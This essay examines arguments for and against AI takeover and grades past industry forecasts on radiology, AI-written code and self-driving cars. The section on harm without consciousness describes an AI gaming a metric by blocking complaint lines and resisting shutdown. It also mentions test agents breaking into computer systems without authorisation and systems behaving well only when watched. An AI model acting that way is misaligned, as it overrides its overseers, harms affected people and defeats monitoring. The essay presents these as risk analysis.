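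Landgrebe and Smith's book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, has the subtitle "Artificial Intelligence without Fear". Rapaport sets out how they get from their main argument, that nobody can model a system as complex as the brain, to the claim in the title. In shortened form:

1. Nobody can emulate the human brain, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible.
2. A machine with greater powers than a human being would also have to be an AGI, so it is impossible too.
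3. The singularity requires such machines, so it will not happen.
4. Therefore machines will never rule the world.

If the first step is right, the second and third follow. The fourth also needs the premise that only a machine with general intelligence could take power from people. Landgrebe and Smith do not deny that narrower systems will become very powerful, and the reviewer at Astral Codex Ten notes that they expect such systems to transform our lives. The reviewer objects that machines may already rule in a sense, since algorithms select much of what people see on social media. This stretches the word "rule", because companies own those algorithms and can switch them off. Still, the example shows that a system can influence people without general intelligence.

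The same reviewer suggests that Landgrebe and Smith may have found an argument against AI safety instead of one against AI. Engineers often build things they do not fully understand. If no one can model a complex system well enough to predict it, and engineers build an intelligent machine that is such a system, no one will be able to prove that the machine is safe. Engineers might still gain confidence in it by testing, as doctors do with a drug whose action they cannot fully explain. But someone who accepts Landgrebe and Smith's views on complexity has reason to be more afraid of such a machine.

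### Bringsjord on belief in the singularity

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, attack the reasons people give for expecting an intelligence explosion. They consider beliefs about things that would be very important but that nobody has yet seen, and distinguish three standards for holding them:

- Rationalism: one should have a proof, or at least a good deductive argument.
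- Empiricism: one should have perceived the thing directly.
- Fideism: one may believe without evidence, or even against it.

They say that the abstract arguments for the singularity fail and that observable evidence counts against it. For example, they say a sharp toddler "makes a mockery of" any machine that tries to converse. They conclude that believers in the singularity are fideists, and that fideism has no place in science or engineering.

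The toddler example was reasonable in 2011, but programs can now hold long conversations, so the same observation today would count in favour of the singularity. The three standards also leave little room for weighing trends and partial evidence, which is how people normally forecast technology. No one could have proved in 1960 that people would reach the Moon, and no one had seen them do it, yet an engineer who expected it was not relying on faith. Bringsjord and Bringsjord allow weaker versions of rationalism, which accept arguments short of proof. Chalmers's argument might qualify under those versions, and one would then have to judge its premises on the evidence.

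Comparisons with religion are common in this debate. Geraci and Robinson describe Geraci's view that the forecasts of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec take their structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The resemblance may help explain the forecasts' appeal, but a forecast that resembles a religious prediction can still come true.

Selmer Bringsjord has also used computability directly against the singularity. As Chalmers reports in a reply to his critics, Bringsjord's main argument concerns the later stages of the explosion:

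1. Superintelligent machines would have to compute things that no Turing machine can.
2. The AI systems that start the process are equivalent to Turing machines.
3. A system at that level can never create one above it.
4. Therefore the process never reaches superintelligence.

A second argument is that people are already above the level of Turing machines, so AI will not even catch up with them.

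Chalmers objects to the first premise of the main argument. If human minds are computable, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein are all at the same level in Bringsjord's sense, although they differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of that level, so a machine could be far more intelligent than any person without computing any non-computable functions.

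Chalmers also rejects the third premise. The theory of computation shows that a program cannot produce the values of a non-computable function from its own resources and digital inputs, but this does not prevent the program from having a device built that can. If nature contains a process that does hypercomputation, an ordinary AI system could study it and send a factory computable instructions for building a machine that uses it. Against the second argument, Chalmers says that Gödel's theorem gives little reason to think people can do more than Turing machines, and that if they can, engineers might use the same natural processes.

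Bringsjord has a better objection that does not depend on non-computability. In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), he says that predictions based on the speed of computers reflect "some kind of hardware fetish". The hard part is finding out which process to run, and a faster machine does not do that. Chalmers had also said in 2010 that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, but he still thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100. Bringsjord and Chalmers disagree about whether minds are computable, but they can agree that faster chips are a poor basis for a forecast.

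### Bishop on machines without understanding

Bishop thinks Hawking was wrong about the singularity but right that AI could threaten human existence. His case against a takeover is as follows:

1. Running a program cannot produce consciousness.
2. Running a program cannot produce understanding, as Searle's Chinese room shows.
3. Mathematicians have an insight that no algorithm has, as Penrose argued.
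4. So people will always have some abilities that computers lack, and a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the system alone.
5. A machine without consciousness, understanding or insight cannot form goals of its own. Anything that looks like a goal only reflects what its designer wanted.
6. So no robot would set out to subjugate people unless an engineer had explicitly programmed it to.

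Bishop supports the first claim with an argument he calls "Dancing with Pixies". When a computer runs a program on a particular input, it passes through a definite series of states. Over the same period, a rock also passes through a series of states as its atoms move. We can pair the rock's states, in order, with the computer's. Under this pairing, the rock has run the program too. If running the program were enough for an experience, the rock would have that experience, and so would other objects, such as a cup of tea. Bishop finds this unbelievable, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for an experience.

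Chalmers and others have criticised arguments of this kind. A computer would have passed through different states if given a different input, but the pairing does not make the rock respond to inputs at all, so one can deny that the rock runs the program. Whoever is right, the argument is about experience and assumes that the computer gives its usual outputs. The Chinese room also assumes that the outputs are right. Neither argument sets any limit on capability, so only Penrose's argument could support Bishop's fourth step, and Bishop does not defend that argument in detail.

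Even if people always had some ability that computers lacked, that ability might not help with a given task. Bishop expects computers to keep getting better at chess, for example, and a person who overrules a much stronger chess program will usually make its play worse.

Bishop himself fears what he calls "Artificial Stupidity". He belongs to a committee that campaigns for limits on military robots, and he doubts that such robots could obey the laws of war, which require soldiers to tell combatants from civilians and to use no more force than the situation justifies. He quotes a Human Rights Watch report in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would understand the scene and hold fire, but a robot might detect one person running towards it and two people with weapons.

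In 2010 South Korea placed robots with machine guns along its border with North Korea, operated by people in a nearby command centre. Bishop imagines North Korea doing the same, and a small incident between two largely autonomous robot armies escalating into nuclear war. The danger in this scenario comes from arming machines that do not understand what they are doing, rather than from machines that have surpassed people.

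He also tells of two programs that set prices for second-hand books on Amazon. In April 2011 their competition drove the price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, to $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 for shipping. This could happen if one program always set its price 0.2% below the other's, while the other always set its price 25% above the first's. Each rule is harmless alone, but together they would raise the price by almost a quarter every round. A book that started at $100 would cost over $23 million after 56 rounds.

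The example counts against the last step of Bishop's argument. The machines set a price of $23 million, though no engineer had explicitly programmed either one to do so and neither had a goal of its own. Similarly, a machine could seriously harm people even if nobody programmed it to and it had no desire to.

### Harm without understanding or consciousness

Malice is not part of the usual argument for catastrophe. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a line quoted on the blog dw2blog, that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it can use your atoms for something else. What worries him is a capable machine with a goal that leaves out something people care about. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

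1. Engineers give a system a goal that they can measure, such as reducing the number of power cuts that customers report.
2. The system searches for actions that score well by this measure. Repairing cables would do so, but so would blocking the telephone line on which customers complain.
3. The system scores badly if someone switches it off or takes away its equipment. If its search covers such events, it will therefore favour plans that prevent them, whatever the original goal was.
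4. If the system is capable enough, it may carry out such a plan before anyone can stop it.

None of these steps includes a claim about experience or understanding. A chess program has no wish to win, but it will still take its opponent's queen if that leads to checkmate. Whether a system could carry out the fourth step depends on how well it can plan, deceive people and break into computers, and testers can measure all three abilities. In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into another company's computer systems without authorisation, and the harm was clear without knowing whether the agents were conscious.

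*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) leaves consciousness aside for a similar reason. A system could be dangerous if it can tell when people are monitoring it and behaves well only then, and researchers can look for this by comparing its behaviour with and without monitoring. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty to regulate AI, also calls sentience completely irrelevant to the danger.

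Some pessimists even treat a lack of consciousness as part of the problem. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers say about AI risk into chains of premises. In five of these chains, four speakers argue that a superintelligent machine need not be conscious or resemble a human mind, and that people might therefore fail to foresee what it would do. Telling these speakers that machines will never be conscious would not reassure them.

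*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) takes the opposite view, that machines would be safer if everyone could be sure they felt nothing. One of its arguments uses the "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much more out of life than anyone else that giving it everything would maximise total happiness. An AI system that treated itself as conscious on a vast scale might conclude, by correctly applying its moral principles, that it should replace humanity. A system with good grounds for classing itself as unconscious would not have this reason to replace humanity, or any reason to protect itself from suffering.

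This link between consciousness and risk is real, but it depends on what the system and its makers believe. An unconscious machine that had learned from human writing to call itself conscious could reach the same terrible conclusion. The proposal would also leave the power-cut problem unchanged, because the system in that example protects itself, but not for its own sake. The paper accepts that people could still use unconscious AI in extremely dangerous ways.

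Non-computability could make a catastrophe less likely if it kept machines from becoming capable enough to cause one. Hawking's forecast, for example, requires machines that outdo people in general, and it would fail if people had some non-computable ability that was decisive in a conflict. No one has identified such an ability. Seeing that a Gödel sentence is true would not help anyone defend a power grid. Some threats also require no intelligence. The smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

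### Cures, cheap labour and uploaded minds

Amodei's forecast about medicine depends only on what AI systems can do, because a drug's effect on patients does not depend on what went on inside the machine that designed it. Someone could still argue that new ideas in biology require non-computable insight. The recent results in mathematics make this less plausible but do not settle it, because biologists also have to wait for experiments. Amodei accepts that experiments and clinical trials take time, and that some systems are too chaotic for even a very powerful AI to predict much better than people can. For these reasons, his forecast could prove far too optimistic even if the mind is a Turing machine.

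The forecast of cheap labour mostly doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious, but there are exceptions. If people want a nurse or a friend who actually cares about them, a machine that felt nothing would not give them what they want, however well it behaved. Kurzweil's forecast that the universe will wake up depends on consciousness even more directly. If machines cannot be conscious, they might fill the galaxy as he expects without waking the universe up.

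Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer. Chalmers describes one method in which technicians freeze a brain, slice it into thin layers, record all the neurons and their connections, and run a simulation of the result. In another, tiny devices replace the neurons one at a time while the person is awake. Marks rejects all such plans in *The Software of the Gaps*:

1. Much of a person is non-computable, including the ability to have experiences.
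2. Only the computable part of a person can go into a computer.
3. What remains after uploading would therefore not be a person.

Here opponents of mechanism have a much better case than they do against cures or cheap labour, because someone who hopes to live on as software needs more than correct outputs. At least three things would have to be true:

| What the person needs | What would prevent it |
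|---|---|
| The upload behaves as they would | A non-computable process in the brain that affects behaviour |
| The upload is conscious | Experience depends on living tissue, or on something else that a computer lacks |
| The upload is the same person | Being the same person requires the same brain or body |

Marks treats the first two as one. If the brain's behaviour is non-computable, no digital copy could match it in every situation. But if Searle is right, even a copy that behaved perfectly might feel nothing, and a person who paid for immortality would then have bought only an imitation. So Marks may be right about uploading even if he is wrong about non-computability.

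Chalmers thinks that uploads would be conscious, and argues for it from the gradual method. Suppose that each device does exactly what the neuron it replaces did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. Then one of the following must happen to their consciousness:

- It disappears suddenly, when a single neuron or an even smaller part is replaced.
- It fades gradually, although the person goes on saying that everything looks and feels normal.
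- It stays as it was.

Chalmers considers the first extremely unlikely. The second would mean that someone could lose most of their experience without noticing, which he also finds hard to believe. That leaves the third. Someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue can reply that the setup guarantees the person will never complain, so the lack of complaint isn't evidence either way. Chalmers grants that fading is logically possible. He also predicts that once people have friends with partly artificial brains, few will doubt that those friends are conscious. That may be true, but the friends would behave the same way in all three cases.

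The argument also assumes that devices can imitate neurons. Chalmers says that if a neuron's responses are non-computable, no program could duplicate them. So if Penrose's theory is right, uploading would face a serious obstacle, though replacing neurons with devices that use the same physics might not.

Even a conscious upload might not be you. If technicians could scan your brain without damaging it, you would still grow old while the copy lived on. Chalmers compares the copy to an identical twin, whose survival might console you, but you would not be the one surviving. He has no settled view on whether an upload would be the same person. These doubts apply equally to a perfect biological copy, so they don't depend on whether minds are computable.

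Amodei wrote in 2024 that mind uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably too difficult to achieve in the five to ten years he was describing. His forecast of cures and prosperity does not depend on it, so a proof that uploading could never work would refute Kurzweil's promise of digital immortality but not Amodei's main predictions.

### Sceptics who do not appeal to non-computability

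The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both kinds of forecast without claiming that minds are special. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, because organisations have to change how they work, and because people adopt new tools cautiously in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm.

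They answer the fear of catastrophe by distinguishing intelligence from power. However clever a system is, it can do great harm only if it has access to important things, and they expect people to demand that it prove itself on less important tasks first. They also think people can control AI systems by auditing them, monitoring them and limiting their access. They do not claim to have shown that a disaster is impossible, and they recommend making society more resilient to many kinds of accidents and attacks.

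Proving whether or not the brain is a Turing machine would hardly affect this case. It depends more on how quickly businesses and hospitals adopt AI, how reliable the AI is once they do, and whether people test systems before trusting them. Courts have let opaque programs influence prison sentences, which is a reason to doubt the last point. Companies that fear losing to a competitor may also skip the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that such failures call for better rules, which have made other dangerous technologies safer.

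The mathematical results are a partial exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's account. An AI system can prove a theorem without anyone reorganising a factory or running a clinical trial, so progress in mathematics could be very fast. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found that their agents failed at research that needs judgement about messy evidence. If AI systems learned to do that kind of research well, including research on AI itself, one of the main constraints on the speed of progress in Narayanan and Kapoor's account would weaken.

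The philosopher David Thorstad also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, but his doubts are about how fast machines could improve, not whether they could match people. In many fields, each new advance takes more work once researchers have made the easy ones, and the same may be true of machines that try to improve themselves. If so, AI could pass the human level without getting far beyond it. That would undermine the third of Chalmers's premises but leave the first intact. Records of the resources each improvement in AI takes would be far better evidence about the third premise than Gödel's theorem.

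## How the predictions of industry figures and their critics have fared

Company heads, researchers and sceptics have made smaller predictions about AI for specific dates, many of which have now passed. Nobody can yet check most forecasts of an AI catastrophe or utopia.

### How to grade a prediction

Five questions help in grading a prediction:

- What exactly did the person say? "Will" and "may" are different claims.
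- By what date was it supposed to happen?
- What observation would show that it had or had not happened?
- Who makes that observation?
- Does the speaker gain from being believed?

A speaker who gains may still be right, but there is then more reason to want someone else to do the measuring.

Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the next year. A month later he defined AGI in nearly the same words. The prediction has a clear date, but "smarter" has no agreed measure, so people who agree on every fact about the machines could still disagree about whether he was right. A supporter can point out that by the end of 2025, language models could answer exam questions in more subjects than any one person could. A critic can point to the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026, whose papers reviewers firmly rejected.

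Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that machines will reach human level by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer for two hours and each of three people for two hours. The bet should produce a clear winner, but the result may not settle whether machines have reached human level, because people disagree about what passing a Turing test proves.

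### Dated predictions from the industry

| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at most | Missed for the job as a whole | Hospitals and labour statisticians |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed | Anyone could check |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | No agreed measure | Nobody |
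| Mark Zuckerberg, January 2025: Meta and other companies will have an AI that can work as a mid-level engineer | 2025 | No agreed measure | Nobody outside the companies |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed across the industry, and probably at Anthropic | Outside surveys, and Anthropic for its own code |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI says it succeeded | OpenAI |
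| Amodei, March 2025: models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | 2027 to 2029 | Not yet due | |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Not yet due | |

The only clear success in the table is self-reported. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built its research intern, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly, but on open-ended questions, so their failure does not contradict OpenAI's claim. Outsiders would need to set the tasks and judge the results to confirm that claim.

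### Radiologists

Hinton made his prediction at a conference in Toronto in November 2016. Kawthalkar, in *Should I have become a radiologist?*, quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), Hinton gave ten years as the upper limit. He also said people should stop training radiologists immediately. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the two leading AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about machines from his advice about training.

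The advice was bad, because demand for radiologists has grown. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* notes that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. The average radiologist in the United States earned $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Radiologists told CNN that the demand probably came from an ageing population and greater use of scans.

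These numbers do not directly test the prediction. Hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read every scan better, because radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. The Decoder reports that Hinton now thinks he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, although he still believes he was right about the general direction. He says AI is making radiologists more efficient and more accurate.

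### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's prediction is a good test of the method because he gave a number and a date. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He said programmers would still decide what to build and whether a design was secure. He did not say whose code he meant, or whether it included code that people run once and throw away.

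If Amodei meant all professional programmers, he was wrong. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions in the programming language Python in the United States. Fortune (2026) presented this as the current share, but the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, dates the finding to the end of 2024, before Amodei spoke.

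ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026) reports a later and more useful survey, in which the software company JetBrains questioned more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they estimated that AI agents had generated about 47% of their code from start to finish in the previous month, and that they had written about 27% without AI help. Developers may misjudge these shares, but their errors would have to be very large for the true figure to be 90%, and the survey took place almost a year after Amodei's deadline.

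Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the figure covers only Google and that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

A more generous reading is that Amodei was talking about Anthropic. In October 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". The best outside check, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* from the same month, estimates that AI wrote about 50% of Anthropic's merged code, meaning code added to a shared code base. The share would be closer to 90% if it included everything that was at all useful, such as scripts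 run once.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based its estimate partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders cannot fully check it. Anthropic's later figures suggest that the prediction was early rather than far off. In January 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure of more than 80% of merged code for May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining code was not written by people either.

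These numbers come from Anthropic, which sells a coding tool. Redwood Research notes that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his prediction had come true and to make progress seem fast. It recommends that Anthropic publish precise figures in its formal reports, which have more safeguards against false claims.

The share of code is also a poor measure of how much faster people work. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, suggests some reasons: AI code may be longer than human code that does the same job, and people may use AI to write low-value code they would not have written before.

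In a March 2026 poll of Anthropic's research teams, the median employee estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. But METR quotes a formal Anthropic report that put the overall speed-up in research and development "well short of" a factor of two. A prediction that AI would write 90% of the code could therefore be right even if the people who wrote the rest worked only somewhat faster.

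### Self-driving cars

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of them has come true, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

Musk has continued to make such predictions. In October 2025 he said that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November he was talking about doubling a fleet of 30. He had also wanted to expand to six other cities by the end of 2025, but Tesla was not operating the service in any of them by then. Tesla made money from earlier promises, because many customers paid in advance for software that was supposed to let their cars work as driverless taxis.

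Brooks's count depends on what "self-driving" means. By the end of 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying passengers in five American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software has low confidence about what to do, the car can request help from a person in a control centre. Brooks does not count Waymo as a success because, he says, executives had promised cars that needed no such help, though many passengers would say that the car drove itself.

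### Brooks's own scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published three tables of his own predictions, about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He labelled each prediction "by" a certain year, "no earlier than" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks grades seven more predictions, some of them up to eighteen months early, and leaves nineteen ungraded. For example, he predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in fifty of the hundred biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo planned to reach ten cities in 2026 and would have to reach fifty in 2027 to prove him wrong. He also predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and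 getting out of bed, before 2028. He says nobody has yet shown a robot that can do even one of these reliably.

This is a good record, and few other forecasters have published theirs so openly. But Brooks grades himself, and some of his grades are generous. In 2018 he predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He still counts the prediction as open, because of the people in the control centres and Waymo's being less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. His grade for the prediction about fifty cities does not depend on this definition, since he agreed to count services like Waymo's.

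Brooks also predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on the next big thing "beyond deep learning", and he says this was large language models. He got the timing right, but language models are a form of deep learning, as he makes clear in his own account of their history. He had expected something else, perhaps a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions are wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. If he says that something will not happen before 2032 and it happens in 2090, he was right, although he may have been far too optimistic. He now considers two of his predictions about people on Mars wildly optimistic, but expects to mark them as "not wrong" when their dates arrive.

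He also has an interest in the outcome, since he runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots and harshly criticises companies that make humanoid ones. That does not make his criticism wrong, as he has built robots for decades and gives detailed reasons, but the fifth question applies to sceptics as well.

### Herbert Simon, Hubert Dreyfus and Gary Marcus

Confident forecasts and confident doubts about AI go back to the field's beginnings. In 1957 the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue became the first computer to beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1965 Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and that prediction had plainly failed by 1985.

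Hubert Dreyfus was his best-known opponent. In a 1965 report, Dreyfus observed that no chess program could yet play even at amateur level. Two years later the program Mac Hack beat him, and AI researchers celebrated this as a refutation. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of 1965 and had not predicted what later ones would do. He was right about the exact wording, so the game did not refute him.

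Hubert Dreyfus's broader criticism, of programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, has held up better than his opponents expected, since such programs never learned to converse freely. But the title of his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, suggested a limit on computers in general, and language models, which can converse freely, also run on digital computers.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a leading critic of language models, has made both vague and precise claims. The title of his March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", is a vague one because it gives no date or measure to test it by. If it meant that deep learning would stop improving, it was wrong. Marcus can reply that his complaint was about reliability, and language models do still make things up.

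A few months later he offered Musk a much clearer bet of $100,000. He listed five tasks and bet that AI would not manage three of them by the end of 2029. One was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and another was to convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Claude agents have since written a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is a large step towards the proof task, but the task requires a system that can do this for any proof. Musk did not take the bet, but anyone can still check the prediction in 2030.

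### Predictions that something will never happen

Lucas, Penrose and Marks argue about what machines can do in principle, so their claims have no dates. One success is enough to refute a claim that machines will never do something, but no amount of waiting can confirm it, because machines might still do it later. Waiting to see whether a program halts presents the same problem.

Promises without dates have the opposite problem. If someone says that machines will eventually do any job, a success would confirm the claim, but no failure could refute it, because the speaker can always ask for more time. Adding a date makes both kinds of claim testable, as Brooks does when he defines "not in my lifetime" as not before 2050.

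Some claims of impossibility have failed or nearly failed. Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state Busy Beaver value, but an online group proved it in 2024. Landgrebe and Smith claimed that nobody could collect enough data to train a network for conversation. ChatGPT appeared within months, though they can reply that it does not always respond appropriately.

Other claims remain unrefuted only because nobody can test them. If Marks's claim that AI will never have emotions, creativity or understanding refers to inner experience, nothing a machine did could prove him wrong, so the lack of a refutation is no evidence that he is right. His claim that AI will never replace lawyers is easier to test, because people can count lawyers, although the law might require human lawyers however good the machines became.

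### Forecasts by groups

Surveying many people may reduce the influence of any one person's enthusiasm or financial interest. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert in its survey is substantially underestimating progress.

In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, the institute asked participants how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The AI experts gave an average probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise does not show that the probabilities were wrong, since events with a probability of 8.6% do happen, but the institute's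 later finding about the median expert suggests that this was not just bad luck.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite error and overestimated the speed of progress. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research and far surpass people. Early in 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. The group graded its own work, but it admitted that its predictions were too fast and published its comparisons, so others can check them.

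Experts can underestimate AI's progress on tests while enthusiasts overestimate how quickly that progress will change the world, because a good test score may come years before a reliable product.

### Whether computability explains the errors

If a digital computer eventually does what someone predicted, non-computability cannot have caused the delay. When Herbert Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion passed in 1967, an algorithm could have met it in principle, but engineers lacked a good enough program and a fast enough machine. The same is true of Amodei's prediction about AI-written code, at least at Anthropic, where newer versions of Claude, all running on digital chips, have written a growing share of the company's code.

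The other late predictions have ordinary explanations. Hinton mistook one part of a radiologist's job for the whole of it. Tesla could not get permits to run its service in the six other cities. Brooks expected electric cars to reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and he now thinks even that is far too early, partly because the government withdrew its subsidies. He blames the lack of robots for elderly people on too little basic research and unsolved problems with materials, design and force control.

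People still help Waymo's cars, and a defender of non-computability could argue that the rare situations that confuse the cars may require human understanding. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 does not clearly support that argument. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions, but the cars already had a rule to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop. Waymo said that the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a person as a precaution, and that there were so many requests at once that the replies came late. The company planned to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

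In a harder case that Brooks describes, a Waymo car kept trying to squeeze past a delivery lorry outside his house, although a long load stuck out into the car's path, and he had to block it with his body. He says that any human driver would have seen what was happening and turned round. This was a failure of judgement, but nothing about it suggests that the right decision was non-computable. To make that decision, a program would have had to recognise the load and a worker, and predict that the lorry would leave uphill.

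Ideas about computability contributed to some of the sceptics' errors. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, took the failure of known mathematical methods as a sign that no method could work. Brooks expected slow progress because companies take a long time to test, pay for and install new machines. He did not claim that any of the tasks was beyond an algorithm. His predictions with specific dates have been more accurate than most of the industry's.
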